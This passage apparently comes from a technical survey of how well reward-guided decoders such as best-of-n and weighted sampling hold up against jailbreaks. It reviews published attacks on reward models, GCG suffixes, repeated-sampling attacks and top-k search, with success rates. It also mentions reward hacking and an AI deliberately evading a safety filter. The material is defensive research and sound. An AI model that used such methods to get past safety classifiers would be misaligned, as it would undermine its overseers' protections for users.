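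The reward could also change suddenly with the length of the text. In the weaker version of the attack, the average reward was about 7 for the first 1,792 tokens and above 30 for all 2,048. A developer who tested only shorter samples of the same text would have missed the problem.

The favourable Skywork result in constrained best-of-n therefore depended on the candidates coming from Qwen, the base model in that experiment. The same reward model gives much higher scores to some text that Qwen would almost never write.

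### Adversarial training of reward models

A reward model can learn from such attacks, at least to some extent. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced Adv-RM, which trains an attacking language model to write answers that the target reward model scores above a typical answer but a second reward model scores very low. When the two reward models disagreed this strongly, the answer was usually bad.

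Human judges compared 50 pairs of answers for each of three large reward models and found that the attack had worked, with the reward model preferring the worse answer, in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. One model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another tolerated nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the third overrated answers without punctuation.

Bukharin and colleagues repaired smaller reward models, with 8 billion parameters. They added about 1,000 of these answers to each model's training data, paired each answer with an ordinary one marked as better, and retrained the model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

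They then used the repaired models to train language models by reinforcement learning. Reward hacking appeared after about three times as many training steps as usual, according to the paper's introduction (the results section gives two to three times). The whole procedure took three times as much computation. In the experiment with a simulated true reward, the best quality reached during training improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality declined later.

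Bukharin and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks. Their only safety result is accuracy in the safety category of the original RewardBench, which was 85.4% with ordinary training and 85.1% with Adv-RM. The models trained with Adv-RM had learned to reject strange, low-quality answers, which is different from learning to reject fluent, dangerous ones.

Redwood's doubt also applies to the two-round result, since the repaired model may have learned to recognise only the kinds of answers this attacker produces. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM also misses bad answers that both reward models overrate, because it relies on the models disagreeing. Two safety models trained on similar data could easily make the same mistake about harmful answers.

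### From a high-scoring answer to a jailbreak

All these attackers could change the text of the answer that the scorer evaluated. A chatbot user can't.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Feedback used |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | The story and its continuation | Classifier score, with word suggestions from the tool |
| Tiwari and colleagues, optimised tokens | Up to 100 tokens added to a solution | Gradients of the reward model |
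| Zhang and colleagues | The whole answer | Reward scores |
| Bukharin and colleagues | The whole answer | Scores from two reward models |
| A chatbot user | The prompt | Usually only the returned answer |

An attack on the answer succeeds if some text y has a misleadingly high score r(x,y). To jailbreak a reward-guided decoder, a user has to find a prompt for which the base model writes a harmful answer that still gets selected. The nonsense found by Zhang and colleagues would not achieve this, because it contains nothing harmful and an ordinary base model would practically never produce it.

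The base model's probability p(y|x) strongly protects both weighted sampling and best-of-n here. Suppose a 2,048-token passage of nonsense scores 26 points above a normal answer and β is 1. The reward then multiplies the passage's odds relative to that answer by about 200 billion. But even if the base model gave each token a probability of one in ten, which is high for nonsense, the whole passage would have a probability of 10^−2048, too small for the reward to make a practical difference.

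Redwood Research knew about this gap and considered restricting its attackers to choosing a prompt that would lead the generator into a failure. It let them write the continuation as well, partly because the restriction would have slowed the collection of examples. The other reason was that a future AI system might deliberately try to get past the filter, and its outputs might then look nothing like the generator's ordinary ones, so every weakness in the classifier would matter. Because attackers could write the continuation, 26 minutes is the time needed to find a weakness in the classifier, not the time a user would need to make the whole system fail.

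A user may not need to find a new weakness, however. A draft summary of the project for the Alignment Newsletter mentions the idea of looking for prompts that make the generator especially likely to write violent continuations. This is the contamination problem from constrained best-of-n, and Redwood's figures give a rough idea of how serious it could be. If 99% of the continuations of some prompt were injurious, and the first classifier kept its usual accuracy, missing 2 in 2,447 injuries and rejecting 25.5% of harmless sentences, about 10% of the sentences it accepted would be injurious. The system gave up after 100 attempts, so it would return an injurious sentence about 5.5% of the time, nearly 2,000 times the rate on ordinary prompts.

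The classifier can also make mistakes on ordinary text. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of fluent answers, one sound and one with a deliberate flaw, such as invented authority or a missing caveat. The answers in each pair mostly matched in length and style. The reward models preferred the sound answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. Nobody optimised the flawed answers, but a base model could plausibly write similar ones, so they are more relevant to decoding than meaningless text.

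Results on a separate benchmark are somewhat reassuring about harmful requests. Given difficult pairs of answers to requests that a model should refuse, the same eight reward models scored the right answer higher 89% to 98% of the time. These were fixed pairs on unattacked prompts, so the figures don't measure how the reward models perform after an optimiser has changed the request.

### When the scorer also reads the prompt

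The gap narrows if the scorer also takes the prompt as input, because a suffix can then raise the score of a harmful answer without changing the answer. An attacker with the weights of both models could search for a suffix that makes the base model give a harmful answer and the scorer rate it highly.

Changing the prompt can change a reward model's scores. When Tiwari and colleagues changed the numbers in a question but kept the solution, the average score fell by 0.85 with the Qwen model and by 0.45 with Skywork 7B. These drops were appropriate, since the solutions no longer matched the questions. But a decoder that ranks answers by score can choose a harmful answer if the prompt lowers the scores of refusals, even if it doesn't raise the scores of harmful answers.

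The Qwen experiment with optimised tokens comes closest to testing a prompt suffix, because the tokens were placed between the question and the solution. The search failed to raise the score there. This is mildly encouraging, but the experiment covered only eight mathematical solutions and one reward model with no role in safety.

The effect of a shifted score depends on the decoder. In the next table, 20% of the base model's answers are safe. The filter draws answers until one scores above 0.5, and the weighted distribution has β = 1/3.

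| Score of safe answers | Score of harmful answers | Filter | Exact weighted distribution | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

*Probability that the decoder returns a safe answer.*

The second row shows a prompt that raises every score by one point. This defeats the filter but doesn't affect the other two methods, which depend only on differences between answers to the same prompt. In the third row, the prompt nearly removes the difference between the scores of safe and harmful answers. Weighted sampling loses almost all its benefit, while best-of-16 still works because the order is correct. In the last row, the harmful answers score slightly higher than the safe ones, and best-of-16 fails completely.

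A suffix that improves every answer's score by the same amount would therefore be enough against Redwood's filter or SEAT's refusal threshold, but not against best-of-n or weighted sampling. To beat those two methods, the attacker needs a suffix that changes the scores of harmful answers relative to safe ones. This is harder, and neither GCG's standard loss nor the attacks in this section are designed to do it.

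Hiding the prompt from the scorer would remove this route, but the scorer often needs the prompt to understand the answer. In one of Redwood's examples, a character looks at another's hand, and the continuation is a remark that it was his only one. The remark describes an injury only because of the text in the prompt. A developer could score each answer with and without the prompt and use the lower score. An attacker would then have to make both scores wrong, but the system would also reject some answers that are harmless only in context.

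## RePULSe: does lowering the rate of bad outputs also help against GCG?

RePULSe is a training method that changes a language model's weights rather than its decoding, and the trained model answers with a single ordinary sample. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* and attacked the trained models with GCG. Their experiment directly tests whether a method that makes low-scoring answers rarer on ordinary prompts also makes them rarer on optimised jailbreak prompts.

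The method is relevant to decoding because it uses the reward-weighted distribution twice. Like much training on human preferences, it aims for a high *return*, which is the reward minus a charge for moving away from the base model:

average return = average reward − β · KL(trained model‖base model).

The distribution with the highest average return is exactly the reward-weighted one with the same β, so such training targets the distribution that soft best-of-n and QAlign approximate at answer time. RePULSe also samples from a reversed version, in which low-scoring answers are more likely, to find the answers that training should suppress.

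### Sampling bad answers on purpose

Standard reinforcement learning draws answers from the model, scores them, and raises or lowers the probability of each according to its score. It acts directly only on the answers drawn. If a model gives a bad answer once in 10,000 draws, only about one in 40 batches of 250 answers contains one. As training makes bad answers rarer, these corrections also become less frequent.

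RePULSe instead looks for bad answers by sampling from

σ(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · exp(−r(x,y)/τ),

where p is the model at its current stage of training and τ plays the part of β. If the bad answer scores 2 points below all the others and τ is 0.2, its odds rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and σ produces it 69% of the time. Because p is still a factor, σ favours bad answers that the model might really give. As training makes one kind of bad answer rarer, σ shifts to the kinds that remain likely.

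To sample from σ, RePULSe adapts the twisted sequential Monte Carlo that Zhao and colleagues developed in 2024. Simple importance sampling can draw from any *proposal*, a distribution q that is easy to sample from, if each answer gets the weight

w = p(y|x) · exp(−r(x,y)/τ) ÷ q(y|x).

The weight corrects for answers that q produces too often or too rarely. If q already equals σ, all the weights are equal. If q rarely produces the answers that are likely under σ, one or two answers get nearly all the weight and the rest of the batch contributes almost nothing.

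Sequential Monte Carlo applies this correction to unfinished answers, with a twist function ψ that here estimates the average future value of exp(−r/τ). After token t, a partial answer gets the weight

[p(token t) ÷ q(token t)] × [ψ(answer up to t) ÷ ψ(answer up to t − 1)].

If q equals p, this weight is above 1 when the latest token has made a bad ending more likely. The program then redraws its K partial answers in proportion to their weights. If four partial answers have weights 4, 2, 1 and 1, then on average the first gets two copies, the second one, and the others half a copy each. The last step uses the actual reward instead of ψ, so errors in ψ waste draws but don't change the distribution the sampler approaches as K grows.

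The best proposal for a single step multiplies the model's next-token probabilities by ψ. In the 2024 design, this meant either running two large networks for every token or adding ψ to the model as a small extra layer with limited capacity. RePULSe trains the proposal as a complete language model and calculates the twist from it:

log ψ = log q(token t) − log p(token t).

RePULSe weights complete answers, as in simple importance sampling, rather than copying or discarding partial ones. It trains ψ with *contrastive twist learning*, a rule taken from the earlier work, which raises ψ on answers from σ and lowers it on answers from the model as currently reweighted by ψ.

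The contrastive rule pushes q to cover every kind of answer that σ favours. Many other training rules let a model settle on one kind, which may be acceptable for finding a good answer but not for finding all the bad ones. Zhao and colleagues also tried a simpler rule with the same aim, but when every draw for a prompt was identical, it made that answer even more likely, which could trap q in a loop. Under the contrastive rule, the two effects cancel when the draws are identical.

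### The training loss and its rivals

For each batch of prompts, RePULSe works as follows.

1. It draws several answers per prompt from q, scores them and computes their weights.
2. It uses them to move q closer to σ.
3. It draws a separate set of ordinary answers from p.
4. It updates p to raise the average return on the ordinary answers and lower the probability of the weighted bad ones.

The loss for the last step is

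−(average return under p) + α · (average of log p(y|x) under σ).

When the program computes the second term's gradient, it treats σ as fixed. Setting α to 0 gives standard reinforcement learning. Values between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best, because higher ones reduced the average return too much and lower ones left more bad answers.

Zhao and colleagues had first applied the ordinary reinforcement-learning update to the bad answers too. This raised the probability of the least bad ones, and the model soon learned to give answers that were bad but not the worst. They also tried an all-or-nothing σ that kept only answers below a reward threshold. It did worse, probably because q can't learn from a batch with no answers below the threshold.

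The baselines were four other ways of training the same models. REINFORCE compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt. PPO uses an additional network to estimate the expected reward. The third baseline is REINFORCE with an added penalty that grows exponentially as the reward falls. The fourth is RePULSe without the learned proposal, so it searches for bad answers among the model's own samples. RePULSe needs two sets of samples per update, so the baselines got twice as many updates for the same number of samples.

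A toy experiment trained DistilGPT2, a very small model, on one prompt with two-token answers, which made it possible to calculate the total probability of a list of offensive words. REINFORCE and PPO lowered this probability quickly and then made little further progress, while RePULSe kept lowering it throughout training. All the methods reached nearly the same average reward.

### Fewer bad outputs, at some cost in return

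The main experiments used two small models and 20,000 training prompts, a mixture of ordinary and harmful requests.

| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Reward model | DeBERTa-v3-large-v2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B |
| Maximum answer length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
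| A bad output scores below | −5 | −7 |
| β | 0.2 | 2 |
| Test sample | 10,000 prompts, 5 answers each | 2,500 prompts, 4 answers each |
| Training runs per method | 10 | 5 |

Zhao and colleagues read answers and chose the thresholds so that most answers below them were egregiously bad. The thresholds miss some harmful answers but exclude most answers that are merely nonsensical or irrelevant.

The researchers varied each method's settings and plotted average return against the rate of bad outputs. RePULSe achieved a better trade-off in both experiments, although in the smaller one the improvement appeared only at low rates of bad output. The paper doesn't give these rates as numbers, but they were probably around 0.01% in the smaller experiment and 0.3% in the larger one. This estimate comes from the fractions of worst answers over which the researchers also averaged the return, which they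 chose to roughly match the thresholds for bad outputs.

The reward-weighted distribution has the highest possible return but still gives bad answers some probability, so any model that gives them less must have a lower return. In principle, the loss can be tiny. Removing bad answers with total probability b from this distribution and rescaling the rest lowers the return by β · ln(1/(1 − b)), which is 0.006 points for β = 2 and b = 0.003. If high values of α lower the return by much more than this, most of the loss must come from side effects on other answers.

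A decoder could get the same result by redrawing any answer that scored below −7, which would take about 0.3% more draws. RePULSe's practical advantage over such a filter is that it needs no reward model after training.

The improvement also depended on a large penalty, set by β, for moving away from the base model. With smaller values of β, training took longer to converge, and baselines given twice as many updates did much better than RePULSe. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to overtake them with enough training, but they didn't have the computing power to check.

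### The GCG test

The researchers picked ten harmful requests from the held-out prompts, ranging from insults to violent crime, and paired each with the opening of an answer that agrees to the request. GCG then searched for a ten-token suffix that would make this opening likely, running for 250 steps with 512 candidates per step. Both the suffix length and the number of evaluations were half those in the original GCG setup. The researchers drew 1,000 answers to each attacked request and counted the attack as successful if at least one answer scored below the threshold.

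The evaluation took about 40 minutes per training run, so RePULSe apparently ran the GCG search separately on every trained model. In that respect, the test is stronger than RAIN's static tests. RePULSe's defence is entirely in the model's weights, and GCG had access to the gradients of those weights.

The success rates appear only in plots, without printed values. According to the captions, RePULSe has "better robustness over baselines" and an improved trade-off with average return in the smaller setting, but in the larger setting there is an improvement only at higher α. The abstract's description of RePULSe as "more adversarially robust" is stronger than the conclusion in the discussion of the results, which is that it "may provide additional adversarial robustness".

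The small sample justifies the caution. Ten requests and ten training runs give 100 attacks per method in the smaller setting, and five runs give 50 in the larger one. If the true success rate were 50% and all the attacks were independent, the 95% margins of error would be about 10 and 14 percentage points. But every run used the same ten requests. If attacks on each request either always succeeded or always failed, repeating the training would add no information about other requests, and the margin would be about 31 points. The plotted 95% intervals are for averages over training runs, so they probably understate the uncertainty about new requests.

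The baselines didn't all have the same average reward. Plotting attack success against return partly accounts for this, but return combines reward with distance from the base model, so two models with equal returns can differ in both. In the larger setting, the more robust models used a high α, which tends to lower return, so they may have traded ordinary performance for some of their robustness.

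Testing on small models also limits how far the result extends, since small models were the easier targets in the GCG retest by Tan and colleagues. Scaling up could also be difficult because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a well-trained model produces so few bad outputs that the proposal may have little to learn from.

### A fixed opening and a very sensitive success rule

GCG searched for an agreeing opening, but an attack counted as successful if the answer had a low reward. RePULSe could therefore do well in this test by making the usual openings of bad answers less likely, even if the model would still give a bad answer after a different opening. The openings in the test came from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and were edited somewhat to make them more general. They may have suited SmolLM less well, since its sample answers often began by praising the question.

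The choice of attack objective probably matters. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed opening with an objective based on the model's whole distribution of answers. The attack's success rate doubled on Llama 3 and rose from 2% to 50% against circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it begins to produce harmful text. The RePULSe researchers didn't run the equivalent test, which would search for suffixes that directly lower the reward of sampled answers.

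Counting an attack as successful if one answer in 1,000 is bad creates another problem. Even without an attack, 1,000 draws contain at least one bad answer 95% of the time at a bad-output rate of 0.3%, and 10% of the time at 0.01%. These bad-output rates are averages over ordinary and harmful prompts, and the ten requests in the test were all harmful, so their rates without a suffix may well have been higher. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the same requests met this threshold without a suffix. Some of RePULSe's advantage in the attack test may therefore be the advantage it already had without an attack.

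Suppose GCG multiplies the odds of a bad answer by ten on every model. A model that starts at 0.05% rises to about 0.5%, and the attack succeeds 99% of the time. A model that starts at 0.005% rises to 0.05%, and the attack succeeds 39% of the time. The second model is safer, but GCG raises the odds by the same factor on both, so in that sense training hasn't made it harder to attack.

### From trained models to decoders

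The success rule is most sensitive in the cases that reward-guided decoders handle most easily. In the next table, best-of-16 selects with the same reward model that defines a bad output, so it returns a bad output only if all sixteen draws are bad.

| Share of bad outputs under attack | GCG test records a success | Best-of-16 returns a bad output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.10 | practically 0 |
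| 0.001 | 0.63 | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00002 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

*Probabilities, assuming independent draws.*

A training method could lower the share of bad outputs from 0.99 to 0.5, which would make best-of-16 work but leave the GCG test result unchanged. It could also lower the share from 0.01 to 0.0001, which would greatly improve the GCG result but make no practical difference to best-of-16.

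The definition of a bad output also leaves out reward hacking. A harmful answer that the reward model scores too highly doesn't count as bad, so it would go undetected in both training and the attack test. The filter that redraws every answer below −7 would reduce the attack success rate to zero in this test, even if many harmful answers scored above −7. An independent judge would have to read the answers to detect this failure, which matters most when comparing best-of-n with weighted sampling. Such a judge would also be a useful check on RePULSe itself, because the same reward model was used to train the models and to grade them.

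Any real gain from RePULSe likely comes from training, which changes the weights and so can change how the model responds to a suffix. GCG then has to search again on the new model. Decoders leave the weights unchanged, so a static suffix has the same effect on the base model's answers whether the decoder samples by reward or selects the best of sixteen.

A correlation across a few training methods can't establish that a decoder with better average reward will be more robust to GCG. The methods differ in return, in distance from the base model and in their rate of bad outputs before the attack, and any of these could produce the correlation. Comparing decoders on one base model and one set of attacked prompts could remove most of these differences.

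The result is mildly encouraging for training. The researchers describe no GCG prompts in the training data, so any protection against GCG had to carry over from other prompts. They also suggest combining RePULSe with adversarial training, using the learned proposal to search for bad answers to prompts that attackers have already found. If that raised the share of safe answers on strongly attacked prompts, best-of-n and weighted sampling would both have more safe answers to choose from.

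## Attacks and evaluations that take random sampling into account

RePULSe's GCG test counted an attack as successful if one answer in 1,000 was bad. Real attackers can also resend a prompt after a refusal, and a decoder that samples may comply on the next try. If each answer independently has a 2% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in K tries is 1 − 0.98^K. That is 18% for 10 tries, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100.

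If the harm rate falls by a factor of ten, to 0.2% per answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 tries drops to 18%, but 1,000 tries bring it back up to 86%. An attacker therefore needs about ten times as many tries for the same chance of success.

Best-of-n and weighted sampling both draw new samples for every answer, so repeating a prompt helps an attacker against both, though not equally. The next table compares two prompts. For the first, 10% of the base model's answers are harmful, and the reward model scores them all correctly. For the second, 0.1% are harmful, but the reward model wrongly gives them the highest score. Weighted sampling again multiplies the odds of a high-scoring answer by 20.

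| Decoder | 10% harmful, correctly scored: one answer | 50 tries | 0.1% harmful, overrated: one answer | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Weighted sampling | 0.006 | 0.24 | 0.020 | 0.63 |
| Best-of-16 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.016 | 0.55 |

*Probability of at least one harmful answer.*

A weighted sampler with a fixed β always gives harmful answers some probability, even when the reward model scores them correctly, and a persistent attacker can exploit that. Best-of-16 doesn't have this weakness on the first prompt, but on the second prompt both decoders do much worse than the base model alone.

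### Dividing compute between searching and sampling

*Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten et al., 2025) treats an attack as the problem of dividing a fixed amount of compute between improving the prompt and sampling more answers to the prompts already found. Most published attacks use almost all their compute on the prompt. With GCG's default settings, sampling the single answer at the end takes less than 0.01% of the compute.

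Sampling answers takes little compute compared with optimising the prompt. One GCG step takes about as much compute as sampling 90 answers of 256 tokens each. A PAIR step takes as much as sampling a few dozen answers, and a step of the REINFORCE version of GCG takes as much as sampling nearly 400.

Beyer and colleagues ran five attacks on 100 requests from HarmBench and saved every intermediate prompt. They then sampled many answers to each prompt, so they could later calculate what any division of the budget would have achieved. Two of the four models had extra protection. A Llama 3 model had circuit breakers, and a Llama 2 model had been trained to refuse even after starting its answer by partly agreeing.

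| Model | GCG, 1 answer | GCG, 50 answers | PAIR, 1 answer | PAIR, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25 | 73 | 18 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 65 | 12 | 36 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 3 | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover | 6 | 37 | 2 | 12 |

*Attack success rate in per cent, counting a success if any answer is harmful.*

Attacks that sampled more achieved success rates up to 37 percentage points higher than standard attacks with the same compute. They could match the standard attacks' success with as little as a hundredth of the compute. Sampling only at the end worked about as well as sampling throughout the search.

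The models' safety ranking can also change with the number of answers sampled. Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 after one answer and less safe after 50. But with 100 requests, each rate has a standard error of four to five points, so this reversal may be partly chance.

These rates also show why one shouldn't apply the repeated-tries formula to an average. If every request to the model with circuit breakers had a 3% chance of a harmful answer on each try, 50 tries would succeed on 78% of requests, but the attack succeeded on only 12%. Each try must therefore be much more likely than average to succeed on a few requests, and very unlikely to succeed on most.

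Like RePULSe's success rule, these rates don't measure how many requests produced almost only harmful answers, the case that would defeat best-of-16. Anyone with the saved answers could count those requests and, by adding a reward model, compare best-of-n with soft best-of-n under these static attacks.

Beyer and colleagues found that GCG made refusals rarer but, on most models, did not make the remaining answers more harmful. This fits GCG's standard loss, which rewards only an agreeing opening. The REINFORCE version showed the same pattern even though its objective rewards harmful content, and they could not explain why. Of the other attacks, only PAIR consistently found better prompts than the one it started with, and it improved less than GCG. The remaining attacks may owe much of their success to repeated attempts.

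They also designed an objective specifically for repeated sampling. It makes the choice of the first token as unpredictable as possible, instead of steering the model towards one phrase. In a separate comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, this did worse than the standard objective with one answer (29% against 37%) but about equally well with 50 (84% against 79%). A prompt of this kind can succeed while leaving many refusals among the answers, which is when best-of-n works best. Testing best-of-n only with such prompts would therefore overstate its strength.

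A decoder also changes how much compute the attacker needs for each answer. A best-of-16 answer takes as much compute as sixteen ordinary answers, plus the scoring, so a GCG step on the base model takes only as much as about six best-of-16 answers. The best split of the attacker's compute would probably shift back from sampling answers towards improving the prompt.

Judge errors explain some of the reported success, but probably not most of the increase from sampling. Two people checked 400 answers that the judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. They confirmed 59% of those from single-answer runs and 54% of those from runs where the judge had flagged only one of many answers. After a correction for false positives, GCG's success rate over 50 answers was still 70% on Gemma and 62% on Llama 3.1.

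That correction appears to treat the judge's mistakes on different answers to the same request as independent. If some requests repeatedly produce a harmless answer that the judge always flags, the true rates are lower. The corrected single-answer rates also don't match the method as described. For GCG on Gemma, 59% of 25% is 15%, but the paper gives 20%.

### Predicting many tries from a few

Testing every request thousands of times is expensive, especially if each answer requires sixteen draws. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER to predict success over many tries from a smaller number. ("Best-of-N" in the title refers to the attacker's repeated attempts, not to a decoder.)

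The obvious method, applying the repeated-tries formula to each request's measured success rate, underestimates the risk from requests with low success rates. A request that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of showing no success in 100 tries. Its estimated chance of success would then be zero for any number of tries, although its actual chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries is 99%.

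SABER instead assumes that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It fits the curve's two parameters, a and b, to the number of successes for each request. For large N, the share of requests that succeed within N tries is then approximately

1 − c · N^(−a), where c = Γ(a + b) ÷ Γ(b)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The version that worked best in most tests starts from S, the measured success rate after n tries, and predicts

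1 − (1 − S) · (n/N)^a.

If half the requests succeed within 100 tries and a is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 tries is 80%. If a is 0.1, it is only 60%, because more of the remaining requests are very hard to break. (Feng and colleagues at one point describe a small a as meaning that risk grows quickly, which is the reverse of what their formula implies.)

The evaluation of SABER covered 159 HarmBench requests, three attacks, two target models and two judges. Using 100 tries per request, SABER predicted the success rate over 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the naive method. SABER's largest error was about six points.

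The number of tries also changed which attack looked best. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters and capitalisation did worse on the first try than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, the random attack had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%, according to the HarmBench classifier.

False positives also build up over so many tries. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless answers at random would record at least one success in 1,000 harmless answers 99% of the time. SABER would correctly predict this rate, but the rate would be a poor measure of danger. The two judges' rates differed by almost ten points for one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, so judge error may well be important at this scale.

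Feng and colleagues didn't test reward-guided decoders, but their formula suggests how weighted sampling and best-of-n would differ. Suppose the base model answers a request harmfully with a small probability θ, and the reward model is always right. Weighted sampling lowers that probability to about θ/20. The attacker then needs about 20 times as many tries, but *a* stays the same, so success grows with further tries at the same rate as before.

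Best-of-16 lowers the probability that a try succeeds to θ^16, which replaces a with a/16. With a = 0.4, increasing the number of tries tenfold jailbreaks about 60% of the requests that have so far failed against the weighted sampler, but only about 6% of those that have failed against best-of-16.

This advantage depends on a nearly perfect reward model. Suppose 1% of harmful answers score slightly above the safe ones. Best-of-16 returns such an answer whenever it draws one, which happens with probability of about 0.16θ when θ is small. For weighted sampling, the total probability of harm is about 0.06θ. An attacker would need about six times as many tries against best-of-16 as against the base model, and about 17 times as many against the weighted sampler. A small rate of scoring errors can therefore make best-of-16 less safe than weighted sampling against an attacker who keeps trying.

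### How cutting off unlikely tokens changes the result

Most deployed models don't sample from their full distribution. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most likely next tokens. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.95, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps only that token, while top-k with k = 5 also keeps four alternatives.

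Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, measured how much this matters. Their program, BOA, searches a model's possible answers for a harmful one. It first samples ten answers in the ordinary way, then explores unfinished answers, using a judge's scores to decide the order. It considers only answers at least one ten-thousandth as likely as a typical answer of the same length.

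BOA found a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B for 24.22% of 128 harmful requests with no jailbreak added, using the model's default top-p settings. With top-k sampling, it found one for more than 90% of the requests, whether k was 5, 10 or 20.

These figures show whether a search can find a harmful answer, not how often a user would receive one. In the example above, the four extra tokens have a combined probability of at most 0.05, so most answers would still be refusals. The gap may also reflect how easy each search was. Under the default settings, BOA ran out of time on 69.53% of requests, so harmful answers may exist for many of those too. Random sampling with the same number of tokens found harmful answers for only 11.7% of requests.

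BOA also searched for harmful answers to prompts optimised by a version of GCG with more natural target openings. It found one for 39% of requests, compared with 25% for greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. Testing an attack only with greedy decoding can therefore make it look weaker than it is.

A top-p setting that makes refusals more reliable on ordinary harmful requests can, under a successful jailbreak, remove the safe answers that a reward-guided decoder needs, much as SEAT's limit on candidate tokens can. For example, if an agreeing first word has a probability of 0.95, top-p with p = 0.9 removes every other opening, so even best-of-n can't return an answer that starts with a refusal.

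### Suffixes optimised without the scorer

A GCG suffix optimised on the base model alone can fail against a reward-guided decoder because the search received no feedback from the scorer. RAIN's GCG test has this limitation. RePULSe's test repeated the search on each trained model but didn't involve reward-guided decoding.

An earlier experiment shows how misleading old suffixes can be even when the definition of a bad output is perfect. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) separates defining bad output from enforcing the definition. In its test, an output is bad if and only if it contains the word "purple", so every failure must come from enforcement.

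Kim and colleagues trained three models with about 7 billion parameters to avoid the word, and all three did so on every test question. GCG suffixes optimised on the trained models then reduced the defence's success rate to 3.5% or less. The researchers trained the models further on ten such suffixes. The retrained models avoided the word every time against new suffixes optimised on the previous versions, but only 0% to 8.7% of the time against new GCG suffixes optimised on the retrained models.

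The extra training made the search harder. On one model, GCG went from needing a 100-token suffix and 500 steps to needing 300 tokens and 2,300 steps. But testing only the old suffixes would have made the protection look complete.

In a reward-guided decoder, the reward model supplies the definition, and sampling or selection enforces it. Kim and colleagues mention best-of-n and guided decoding as ways to enforce a definition but leave them to future work. Their test would suit these decoders. If the reward is a simple check for the word "purple", an attacker can't fool the scorer. Best-of-16 would fail only if all sixteen answers contained "purple", while a weighted sampler with a fixed β would sometimes return the word even when clean answers were available. Adding known errors to the check would show how well each decoder tolerates a flawed score.

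Nasr and colleagues also found fixed attacks misleading when they tested real defences.

*Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) comes closest to testing this for reward-weighted sampling. For each prompt, Zhou and Wang took the 100 most likely first tokens, sampled continuations after each one, and used a language model to judge what share h of that token's continuations was harmful. Their decoder multiplies each first token's probability by exp(−32h), applies the usual temperature and top-p settings, and generates the rest of the answer normally. This is close to Immune's rule applied only to the first token.

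The attacks were nine fixed ways of rewriting a request, such as role-play, translation or encoding. For each of 100 requests, Zhou and Wang chose the rewriting that caused the most harm without the decoder. They then chose the one that caused the most harm with the decoder.

| Model | Chosen without the decoder: harm before | Harm after | Chosen against the decoder: harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
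| Gemma 3 12B | 97.1 | 56.5 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.2 | 47.8 | 73.8 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 43.5 | 3.7 | 21.8 | 4.4 |

*Average probability of a harmful answer in per cent, before and after adding the decoder.*

On Gemma 3, the decoder seems to reduce harm by about 40 points when the attacker ignores it, but the reduction is less than five points when the attacker takes the decoder into account. The attacker achieved this by choosing differently among nine existing prompts, without optimising anything. A search that could write new prompts would have more ways to succeed.

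Qwen held up much better, probably because it had more safe openings left. Under the most harmful rewritings, 40% of its 100 most likely first tokens led to harmful answers at least half the time, compared with 93% for Gemma 3.

Zhou and Wang present their decoder as a diagnostic tool rather than a practical defence. It needs 1,600 continuations per prompt just to estimate the penalties, and they didn't test best-of-n with the same number of answers. The judge that measured harm also supplied the penalties, so the measured benefit might be smaller with an independent judge.

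### What a fair comparison would require

A fair test of weighted sampling against best-of-n would need to satisfy several conditions.

- Both decoders use the same base model, reward model, temperature and token cut-offs. Either both can give a fixed refusal or neither can.
- Both generate the same number of tokens per answer.
- Both achieve the same average reward on harmless prompts. Otherwise, the result may only show that one decoder followed the reward more closely.
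- The attacker optimises prompts against each complete decoder, with the same budget for both.
- The judge is independent of the reward model, and people check a sample of its decisions.
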